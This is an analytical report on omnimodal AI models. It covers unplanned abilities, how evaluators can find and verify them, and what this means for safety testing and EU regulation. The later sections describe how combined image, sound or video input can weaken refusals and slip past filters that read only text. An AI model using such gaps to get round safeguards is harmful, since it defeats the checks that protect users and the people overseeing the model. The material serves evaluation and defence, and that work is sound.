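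The recogniser's own mistakes also affect the rates. The team ran it on human recordings in nine of the languages, and in all nine it made more errors on those than on Plus's imitations. In Urdu, it got 17.8 words in 100 wrong on the human recordings and 14.9 on Plus's imitations, so the rate for Plus can't mean that the model mispronounced one word in seven.

The result is also easy to explain. The model could already speak all 29 languages in many voices, so light fine-tuning only had to change the voice without damaging the rest. Still, this claim is much better supported than the one about writing code from video, for which the same team gave no score. The table shows that the voices work well in Korean and badly in Danish.

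### Where training on one thing didn't help another

Fine-tuning the voices on a single language may have slightly damaged the model's pronunciation of others. Error rates were higher with the fine-tuned voices than in the imitation test for 19 of the 29 languages. The rate rose from 3.6 to 7.2 in Danish and from 3.6 to 5.6 in Norwegian, but fell from 0.4 to 0.2 in German. The two tests used different voices, which could explain some of the difference.

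Training on sound and video may also have weakened Qwen3.5-Omni's handling of text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes Omni-Plus as on par with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which doesn't process sound. But across 14 text tests, Omni-Plus scored lower on 12, the same on one and higher on one. Most of the gaps are under 3 points, small enough that each alone could be due to chance. The largest is 5 points, on a test with long inputs. Omni-Plus scored higher on all six video tests, so the extra training may have improved its video skills slightly at the expense of text. The two models also had different post-training, which could also explain the differences.

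The BAGEL team found clearer signs of competition in experiments with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. A higher learning rate, which makes the model change more with each training step, helped it learn to generate images but made it worse at understanding them. Giving the two tasks separate sets of parameters worked better than making them share, for the same amount of computation, although this roughly doubled the total number of parameters, which may also have helped. Raising the share of generation examples from 50% to 80% improved generation but had no consistent effect on understanding.

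A skill sometimes doesn't carry over to another task that seems to need it. Veo 3 was far better than Veo 2 at completing a pattern by reflecting it across a line. But it did worse than random guessing when it had to infer from an example that a shape should be reflected and then reflect a new one. It had the same trouble with rotation, though not with changes of colour or size. Fine-tuning can have a similar limit. He and colleagues report that training video models on abstract, computer-made puzzles also improved their results on realistic ones, but only to the extent that the training puzzles covered the skills involved.

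### What the best-supported cases share

Veo 3's maze solving and Qwen3.5-Omni's voices are the best-supported of these cases. In both, the researchers counted successes or errors over many attempts on a test that another system failed. Veo 2 rarely solved a maze, and ElevenLabs produced nothing usable in Thai. Without such a failure, a high score might only mean that the test was easy, which is partly true of the animal-counting result.

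In both cases, the new task was also close to the training. Solving a maze as a video means continuing a picture plausibly, which Veo 3 does routinely. Speaking Korean in a new voice combines a language and a kind of voice that Qwen3.5-Omni had been trained on separately. BAGEL's edits were also close to its training, but they were planned. Writing a web page from a filmed sketch was similarly close to Qwen3.5-Omni's training, but the team published no counts for it.

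No developer has shown that its training data lacked examples of the task, so the measurements are better evidence of what the models can do than of how they learned it. In the video results, Veo 3 handles a short path but goes wrong on a long one, and nearly every model in VGI-Bench scored lower on the hard versions of a task than on the easy ones. So a short demonstration is a poor guide to how a model will do on a longer version of the same task.

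## How can evaluators find and confirm an ability nobody planned?

The Qwen team seems to have discovered by trying the model that it could write code from video. Evaluators can search more systematically by listing every type of input and output a model can handle, then checking which combinations nobody has tested.

### Sixty cells and 215 tests

A request can contain any mix of text, images, audio and video, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, excluding the empty request. A video with its soundtrack counts as video plus audio. The answer can be text, speech, code or a tool call, so a grid of inputs and outputs has 60 cells. Code and tool calls are also text, but they get separate columns because another program acts on them.

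A large number of tests can cover very little of this grid. Nearly all of the 215 tests behind the Qwen team's headline claim are transcription or translation, so they fall in one cell, audio in and text out. The result tables in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* cover some other cells, but they have no results for audio and video in, code out, which is the cell for the Snake and sketch demonstrations. Omni2Web's direct editing test covers a neighbouring cell that has text as an extra input, because the model also receives the page's source code.

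A test can also seem to fill a cell when it doesn't. If a model can answer a question about a video from the picture alone, the question tests only vision. In *UNO-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked samples from several benchmarks for this problem. Only 23% of the sampled WorldSense questions needed both sound and picture, compared with 59% in Daily-Omni and 98% in their own benchmark. They had an interest in finding faults in rival tests, but anyone can repeat the check by removing one input and asking the question again.

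### Which cells to test first

Testing all 60 cells thoroughly would be expensive, but an evaluator can postpone most of them. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the elimination might go like this:

- The Talker reads out what the Thinker has written, so the 15 cells with speech as output mostly repeat the 15 with text. Postponing them leaves 45.
- An image is roughly a video with one frame, so the 12 remaining cells that combine images with video can wait. That leaves 33.
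- Eleven of those have ordinary text as output, which existing benchmarks test most heavily. That leaves 22.
- Eight of the 22 combine sound with pictures. They need the most component skills at once, so separate tests of those skills are the poorest guide to them.

Four of the eight have tool calls as output, and OmniGAIA already tests some of those. The other four take speech plus an image or a video, with or without text, and output code. They are fairly easy to grade because the evaluator can run the code.

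Elimination like this relies on expectations about where abilities will appear, so it can miss unexpected ones. The evaluator should therefore spot-check the other 52 cells. Ten requests in each would take 520 runs. That is enough to detect an ability that works most of the time, but ten failures out of ten are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

### Asking for the same thing in different forms

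Once a cell looks promising, the evaluator can change the form of the request without changing its content. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each with a context and four options. The context might be a photograph of a barking dog, a recording of the bark, or the words "dog barking", and the options come in one of the other two forms. This gives six versions of every question, or 61,320 in total.

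The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each column heading gives the form of the context first, then the form of the options.

| | Audio, text | Audio, vision | Text, audio | Text, vision | Vision, audio | Vision, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 58.9 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 60.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62.0 | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 76.3 |
| People | 92.4 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 95.6 |

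To measure how much worse a model does with audio than with text, Wang and colleagues take the two pairs of columns that differ only in that respect and add up the differences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives

(60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7

or an average loss of about 24 points. The human row matters here, because a recording might simply contain fewer clues than a written description. The same sum for people is −9.5, so the recordings were only slightly harder to identify, and most of the gap reflects a weakness in the model.

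The direction of a matching task also affects the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when choosing a description for a picture than when choosing a picture for a description. A model that fails one version of a task may pass the other, so testing only one version is not enough to show that an ability is missing.

Adding another input doesn't always help either. When Wang and colleagues supplied sound and picture together, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 1 point higher than with the picture alone, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5 points lower. These models are old now and only had to pick an option, so their scores don't measure how well a current model writes code. Evaluators can still use the method for code, and Han and colleagues used a version of it when they replaced the sound in Omni2Web with a transcript.

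Using the same tasks in every form also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 typed requests and 60 of the same requests when spoken. If these were two unrelated sets of 100, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But because the requests are the same, the evaluator can compare the results one by one. If 15 requests worked only when typed and 5 only when spoken, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

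Replacing pictures with written descriptions can also show whether a model needs to see the pictures. Chen and colleagues did this with UNO-Bench, using descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score fell from 70.9 to 65.1, so the descriptions left out something it had used in the pictures. Qwen3-Omni scored 42.1 with pictures and 42.6 with descriptions, so the descriptions were just as useful to that model.

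Without the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 40.3, although guessing would give 25 and nearly all the questions were supposed to need both pictures and sound. It presumably found clues in the sound or the wording. An evaluator who compared its score with both inputs only to guessing would have credited it with about 15 points of audio-visual skill it hadn't shown.

### Predicting the composite score from the parts

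An evaluator who has good separate measurements of how well a model sees, hears and codes can predict how often it should succeed at a task that needs all three. A success rate well above the prediction suggests that the model has an ability the separate tests missed.

Chen and colleagues looked for a general formula of this kind. They gave nine omnimodal models separate tests of audio and vision, then multiple-choice questions that needed both, and fitted what they call a compositional law. With all scores between 0 and 1, it is

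combined score = 1.0332 × (audio score × vision score)^2.1918 + 0.2422

The last number is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.884 for audio and 0.787 for vision. The formula therefore predicts 0.708 for the combined questions, and the actual score was 0.709.

Across the nine models, the formula accounts for 97.6% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 2 points. It is less accurate for some models. It predicts 47% for Qwen3-Omni, which scored 42%, and 42% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 45%, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

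Chen and colleagues emphasise the exponent, 2.19. Because it is above 1, the combined score rises faster and faster as the separate skills improve, and they call this acceleration "the quantitative signature of emergence". Guessing may explain much of this acceleration, because a weak model gets some of its audio and vision points by luck, and those lucky guesses don't help it combine the two skills.

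We can check this by rescaling every score so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, assuming the single-skill questions also have four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores 0.85 for audio and 0.72 for vision, which multiply to 0.60, and its combined score is 0.61. Qwen3-Omni's single-skill scores multiply to 0.37, but its combined score is only 0.23. None of the nine models shows a clear surplus over the product of its single-skill scores, and most fall below it. The strongest model seems to lose less when it combines skills.

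The formula also rests on very little data. Chen and colleagues fitted three numbers to nine models and checked the fit on the same nine. A rival formula fitted even better, accounting for 99.9% of the variation, but it implied that better hearing lowers the combined score, and they rejected it as overfitting. If a formula this implausible can fit so well, nine models are too few to settle which formula is right. They also say that their formula may not hold for a different mix of abilities, and that the benchmark needs harder coding questions.

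For code from video, it is safer to measure the component skills directly and work out what range of results they allow.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a model that edits web pages from recordings can do more than its separate skills would suggest. Each request asks for a single change. The evaluator tests each skill on its own set of 200 requests:

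| Component skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Understanding the spoken words | 90% |
| Finding what the cursor points at, given the correct words | 80% |
| Making the change, given correct written instructions | 75% |

If failures are independent, the model should complete 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 54% of whole requests. On another 200 recordings, it completes 130, or 65%.

The surplus is 11 points. The observed rate has a sampling error of about 6.6 points either way, and sampling error in the three component rates makes the prediction uncertain by about 6.2 points. The combined margin is about 9 points (the square root of 6.6² + 6.2²). The surplus is larger than that, so it is probably not due to chance.

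But it may not be a new skill either, because failures are rarely independent. If the three kinds of failure never happened on the same request, the model would complete 100 − 10 − 20 − 25 = 45% of requests. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would complete 75%, the rate for its weakest skill. The observed 65% is within that range.

To find out how much the failures overlap, the evaluator reruns the three component tests, this time on the same 200 recordings as the whole task. The model passes all three tests on 126 recordings. It had completed the whole task on 118 of those and failed on 8. It had also completed the task on 12 recordings where it fails at least one component test. The difference between 12 unexpected successes and 8 unexpected failures could easily be chance. The evaluator concludes that the model can do the whole task about 65% of the time, and that its separate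 skills account for this.

If the model had instead completed 170 of the 200, or 85%, its score would have been well above the 75% ceiling. The evaluator should then suspect a shortcut before claiming a discovery. Many of the changes may have been easy to guess from the page, or the component tests may have been harder than the real task. A result below 45% would suggest that the skills interfere with one another when the model uses them together.

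### Letting a model propose the tests

The grid and the component tests both depend on a person thinking of the task. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed that job to a language model, which they call the scientist. The model under test is the subject, and it can be the same model. The system runs in a loop:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
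2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes a program containing examples, instructions and a scoring method. It also checks its own work and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The system finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it isn't interestingly different from them.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

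With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. The tasks included code debugging, legal interpretation and logic puzzles. GPT-4o solved a puzzle with 17 clues but failed a simple exercise that required reversing a sentence and changing "dog" to "cat".

The search was far from complete, since the scientist was still classifying about a fifth of its proposals as new at the end. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist for the same subject, it found 2,873 tasks, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that uses echolocation. The choice of scientist evidently affects what the search finds, so it makes sense to use more than one.

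Some of these discoveries are false. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks they checked to be clear and valid. If that rate holds for all 1,330 tasks, about 100 are bad. The automatic scoring agreed with the reviewers fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 averages the share of claimed successes that were real and the share of real successes that the scoring caught. Lu and colleagues report that the scoring accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, so the reviewers must have disagreed with more than 14% of the claimed successes. Agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, where a success would be most interesting.

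One of the paper's successes is doubtful. The task was to describe a solid object given three views of it. If the views are read literally, the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no such object exists. On a looser reading, the object is a block 2 units tall with a pyramid on top. GPT-4o described a square pyramid and never mentioned the sides of the block, yet the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

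A search this wide also turns up lucky results. Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on 1,000 different tasks and attempts each one five times. It will get all five attempts right on about 31 tasks, so it will seem to do those tasks reliably. Evaluators should therefore retest each apparent ability with new examples and a human reviewer.

Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single reply. To search for code from video, the scientist would have to make recordings. It could write a web page, have an automated browser move the cursor, and have a speech synthesiser read the request aloud. The plan for each scene would supply the right answer, so a program could do much of the scoring. The recordings would be tidier than real ones, without hesitations or a wandering cursor, so evaluators would still need to check any success on recordings made by people.

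### Forecasting from smaller models

All of these methods test a model that already exists. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when a later model will gain an ability that current ones lack. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a task earlier in their development than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and that fine-tuning on more examples makes this happen even earlier.

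They describe accuracy on a task as flat until the model's pretraining loss, *L*, falls to a threshold, *E*, and rising steadily after that:

accuracy = A × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing and A is how steeply accuracy rises. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = k × (log *D*)^α + C

To make a forecast, the researchers fine-tune saved copies of a small model on different amounts of data and fit both equations to the results. They then reduce *D* to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting *E* is the loss at which a prompted model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

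They tested this on four benchmarks by fitting the equations to a 3-billion-parameter model and comparing the forecasts with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts met their target of being within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, of the actual result. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. They then held back the more advanced copies of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed.

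| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (word problems in mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These distances are short compared with the forecasts 1,000 times ahead that Snell and colleagues cite for abilities models already have to some degree. The GSM8K figure is also slightly overstated, because one forecast from a more advanced copy narrowly missed the target.

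They also predicted that the ability to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero, would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The target of 0.1 nats is also loose for larger models. By their conversion, 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, so an error of 0.1 could put the predicted size off by a factor of two or three.

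To forecast the ability to write code from video this way, an evaluator would need saved copies of an omnimodal model and at least a few hundred recordings with correct answers. Omni2Web has enough recordings, but the evaluator would have to put all recordings of the same page in either the fine-tuning set or the test set, so that the model couldn't learn the test pages. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as writing code from video does. They also don't know whether the equations would hold for models trained by distillation, as Qwen3.5-Omni was.

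### When a failed prompt is misleading

A model that fails at a task may be able to do it if asked differently. PaLM translated much better when the prompt gave a language's own name for itself, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus edits pages much better if it writes down the instructions first. Test settings can also limit a model's performance. For a fair comparison with simpler models, Chen and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning and switched off reasoning for the two Flash models. Their scores may therefore understate what the Gemini models can do.

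Evaluators try to get the best performance a model can give, which is called elicitation. As they put more effort into it, a failure becomes stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a success becomes weaker evidence that the original model had it.

| Effort | What a success suggests | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One plain request | Ordinary users can get this result | Another wording might work |
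| Many prompts, or a request to plan first | Skilled users can get it | The model may need examples or tools |
| Tools, such as a frame extractor or a browser | The model and its tools can do the task together | The model may need practice with the format |
| Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples | The model probably had most of the skill already | More examples might be enough |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | The training may have taught the skill | The skill is probably out of reach for this model |

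Trying many prompts can also produce a misleadingly good score. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50% and their scores vary independently, the best one will score about 63% on a set of 50 tasks. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because there is no clear line between bringing out an ability and creating it. Snell and colleagues found that the threshold moved gradually as they added examples. They say they don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already present or speeds up its development. Some of the improvement can also be trivial, since a model that has learned only to give the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

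A few controls can help show whether the fine-tuning examples taught the model the task. An evaluator could fine-tune the model only on colour changes and then test it on moving blocks as well. If it improves at both, it has probably not just learned the examples. If a much weaker model also learns the task from the same fine-tuning, the examples probably taught it. The evaluator could also fine-tune a third copy on pages in the right format but with unrelated requests, to measure how much of the gain comes from the format alone. The evaluator should always report the number of examples with the score, since success after 30 examples is a very different claim from success after 10,000.

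### What a report of an unplanned ability should contain

When a developer notices an ability by chance, the observation is a lead, like a result from an automated search. To turn it into a claim others can assess, the developer should test the ability on new tasks and publish the following.

| Part | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Task set | The cell of the grid, how the team chose the tasks, and whether it fixed them before the final test. The tasks themselves if possible |
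| Success rate | The number of tasks and attempts, with a margin of error. Rates for whole tasks and for single steps, since all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress |
| Baselines | The previous model, a rival model, a pipeline of separate models, people, and the score for guessing or doing nothing |
| Controls | Results for the same requests in other forms and with each input removed, plus the rates for the component skills |
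| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and the number of any fine-tuning examples |
| Training data | Whether the team built a dataset for the task, rewarded it or trained on related tasks, and how it searched for chance examples |
| Model size | The same test on every available size and, if possible, on copies saved during training |

For code from video, this needn't be a large project. A team could film 100 requests and give each one to the model in four forms: typed, spoken, as a silent recording with typed words, and as a recording with sound. Three attempts at each form would make 1,200 runs, which a program can score by operating the finished pages. The margin of error on each success rate would be about 10 percentage points at most. Repeated attempts would show how consistent the model is, but narrowing that margin much would require more requests.

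## What does this change for safety testing and regulation?

If people can use a model's skills through speech or video, a developer who tests only typed requests may miss some of what the model can do and what it will refuse to do. For code from video, the concern about missed abilities is fairly weak. The concern about refusals has better support, though the evidence comes mostly from small and older models.

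### Does a new input add dangerous skill?

Qwen3.5-Omni shows no sign of programming better from a recording than from text. It edits pages much worse from a recording than from correct written instructions, and it does slightly worse on typed programming problems than the related vision-language model. Somebody who wanted a harmful program would therefore get better results by typing the request, and a typed test gives a rough upper limit on what the model could write.

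That ceiling holds only if the user can put the request into words. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside specialists tested whether the model could help someone cause chemical or biological harm. They found that it might save trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them, because its answers lacked detail and novelty. Google also warns that tests of a model are an uncertain guide to real harm when a task depends on practical skills such as laboratory technique.

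Live video could make an assistant more useful to novices who can't describe a problem but can show it to a camera. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by having two groups of novices carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, one with an assistant they can only type to and the other with the same assistant plus a camera.

Written questions and answers can't measure some abilities, such as how convincingly a model impersonates someone's voice. Qwen3.5-Omni can copy a voice from a sample the user supplies and make the copy speak another language. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, it had the lowest error rate of four systems in 11 of 12 language pairs (the text says 10, but the table shows 11). The report measures how well the copying works, but describes no test of whether the model refuses to copy someone who hasn't agreed to it.

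### Do refusals carry over from typing to speech?

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. If the training examples are typed, the model may or may not refuse the same requests when they are spoken.

Qwen3.5-Omni's training may have helped it refuse harmful spoken requests. If the round of on-policy distillation included harmful requests, the model's refusals of typed requests would have become the targets for its responses to the same requests when spoken. But the team says that round was meant to improve answers, and doesn't mention harmful requests.

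Research on the internals of such models is also encouraging, because it suggests that they don't need to learn refusal from scratch for each kind of input. Researchers can calculate a "refusal direction" by averaging a model's internal vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each input format in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a collection of harmful requests in text, images, sound and combinations of them. In all three models tested, two of them earlier Qwen omnimodal models, the directions for different formats were very similar, especially in the last layer.

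A shared direction doesn't guarantee equal refusals, though. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

**h** · **r** > *c*

where **h** is its internal state for the request, **r** is the refusal direction and *c* is a cutoff. Adding pictures or sound changes **h**. The same harmful request may then fall short of the cutoff, even though **r** hasn't changed.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that interactions between modalities significantly weaken refusals in omnimodal models, and that a correction called OmniSteer restores refusals without harming the models' general usefulness. This fits the idea that the refusal mechanism is intact but the combined input doesn't trigger it strongly enough. If so, a developer could fix the problem with fairly little effort after finding it.

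### When a model is safe only because it misunderstood

*Omni-SafetyBench* points out that a model can seem safe because it didn't understand the request, which complicates measuring refusals. This matters a lot for recordings, since even the best models in the Omni2Web tests recovered only about half of what people asked for.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever it understands a harmful request and doesn't refuse it.

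| Request | Understood | Refused, if understood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Filmed and spoken, current model | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Filmed and spoken, next model | 95% | 80% | 19% |

The current model looks equally safe with both kinds of request, although it is twice as likely to comply with a filmed request that it understands. The next model interprets audio and video better, so its rate of harmful answers nearly doubles even though its refusal behavior hasn't changed. A developer who had measured only the current model's harmful answers would have no warning of the increase.

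Separating the two causes requires scoring understanding as well as refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this for assistants in wearable devices, which receive video and sound from the user's point of view. It tests ten models, seven of them open, and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge was less reliable at scoring understanding, which is the score needed to detect answers that are safe only because the model failed to understand. On 225 answers, it agreed with three human reviewers 93.8% of the time about whether an answer was unsafe, but only a little over 80% of the time on the parts of the score that measure understanding.

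Models also refuse in different styles. *Safety for Whom?* describes Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals as brief and explicit, while Meta's Muse Spark tends to warn the user and suggest something safer. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, detects written refusals by searching the first 20 characters for phrases such as "I cannot". A manual check found that this worked for the models in that benchmark, but the phrase search could easily miss a refusal in Muse Spark's style.

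*UniSAFE* also suggests that the choice of developer can matter a lot. None of the open models it tested refused unsafe requests or blocked them with an error message, whereas the commercial ones had working safeguards. Because it compares models and not input types, it can't show whether safety differs more between developers or between input types. But having no working safeguards for typed requests is a more basic problem than treating input types inconsistently.

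### What can a monitor catch?

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks a request before the model answers. A filter that reads only text can't inspect a recording unless another program transcribes it first, and a transcript leaves out whatever the speaker was pointing at. A request such as "Make one of these" may be harmless or harmful, depending on the object.

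Filtering the model's output avoids much of this difficulty. The same filter can check code written from a video or from a typed prompt, because the code is text in both cases. This works less well for a copied voice, where the harm can come from who seems to be speaking rather than from the words.

### What developers tested in 2026

The Qwen team's evaluation of Qwen3.5-Omni has two parts, understanding and speech generation. Neither includes safety tests, even for typed requests.

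Google publishes more. Its model cards, short summaries of each model and its tests, include automated checks of how often answers break its content policies. The table shows the change from the previous model in percentage points, with negative numbers indicating improvement. The figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

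| Model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | No change |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash both accept audio and video, but neither model card has a row for audio or video. Specialist teams also tested both models by hand and found no serious problems. The cards don't specify which kinds of input those teams used.

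The Flash-Lite row is the best evidence here that typed tests can't replace the others. The newer model's failure rate on the image test was 21.7 points lower, so the older model must have failed at least 21.7% of that test. The typed test gave little indication of this, since the newer model improved on it by only about one point. The automatic judge may have counted some of those image failures by mistake, because Google found many false positives when it reviewed flagged answers from the other two models.

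Publishing changes instead of rates also hides the most important comparison, which is how well a model refuses image requests relative to typed ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash could show "no change" whether it refuses image requests as well as typed ones or far worse.

For the most severe risks, Google reports results by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than by type of input. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organized the same way. This is defensible if the danger comes from what the model knows, which doesn't depend on the type of input.

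Relying on another model's test results is harder to defend for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model for live spoken and video conversation. Google didn't assess it separately for severe risks and instead used the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more capable and stayed below every critical threshold. That reasoning works for knowledge of chemistry but not for refusals, because a less capable model can easily refuse fewer harmful requests.

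Gemini 3.1 Pro's manipulation results may not apply to Flash Live either, because Pro answers only in text, while Flash Live speaks. If a voice is more persuasive than the same words on a screen, Pro's results could understate the risk from Flash Live. In 2025, a governance expert quoted by Fortune raised a similar concern about Google's plan to publish a fuller safety report once per model family, because adapted versions can behave very differently from the original.

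Google repeats its assessment when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs much better. It looks for such changes with general benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning. An unplanned ability that no benchmark covers wouldn't trigger a new assessment, though outside groups might still discover it in the unstructured testing that Google commissions.

Adding speech to the existing safety tests would take little extra work. For Flash Live, Google converted the prompts from a set of typed travel-booking tasks into synthetic speech and published the score, 90.8%. It could do the same with its content-safety prompts. About 600 requests in each form, typed and spoken, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 5%, and fewer would usually be enough if both forms used the same requests. The test would also need some real recordings, as well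 as some harmless requests, because a model that refused every spoken request would otherwise get a perfect score.

(Google has published more cards since August, including one for its Gemini 3.8 Audio models, so its practice may have changed.)

### What the European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that does. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

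The threshold is a poor way to identify models that accept new kinds of input. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. The second stage of Qwen3.5-Omni's pretraining used 4.29 trillion tokens, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations only if about 390 billion parameters were active for every token. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so that stage alone was very probably below the threshold. The law counts cumulative computation, which presumably includes the training of Qwen3.5, so the finished model could still be above the threshold. But a developer could clearly add sound, and any abilities that come with it, to a smaller model and stay below the threshold.

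The European Commission's power to decide is better suited to such a case. The Commission's *Recital 111* lists a model's "input and output modalities" among the criteria, along with its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission also advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. An omnimodal model that searches the web and calls other software would therefore attract attention under several criteria. But the recital gives the criteria no weights, and listing modalities as a reason to classify a model does not require a developer to test each one.

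Developers can show that they meet the resulting duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. Developers may choose other suitable methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later.

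Few developers will have to follow the Code's safety chapter. Its drafters wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and they warn that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon be out of date. A smaller company with an unusual omnimodal model may therefore have no duty to look for severe risks unless the Commission singles it out.

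Companies that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. According to the law firm BCLP, they must also review their assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it. If users discover a new ability in the first week, the developer may not review its assessment for almost a year unless it treats the discovery as a reason for an early review.

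METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a safety framework based on the Code. The framework calls for strong elicitation and for "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". Open-ended testing is the kind most likely to reveal an ability nobody planned, but a developer could satisfy the wording with typed prompts alone. The AI Office would therefore learn more by also asking which kinds of input the testers tried and how long they spent on each.
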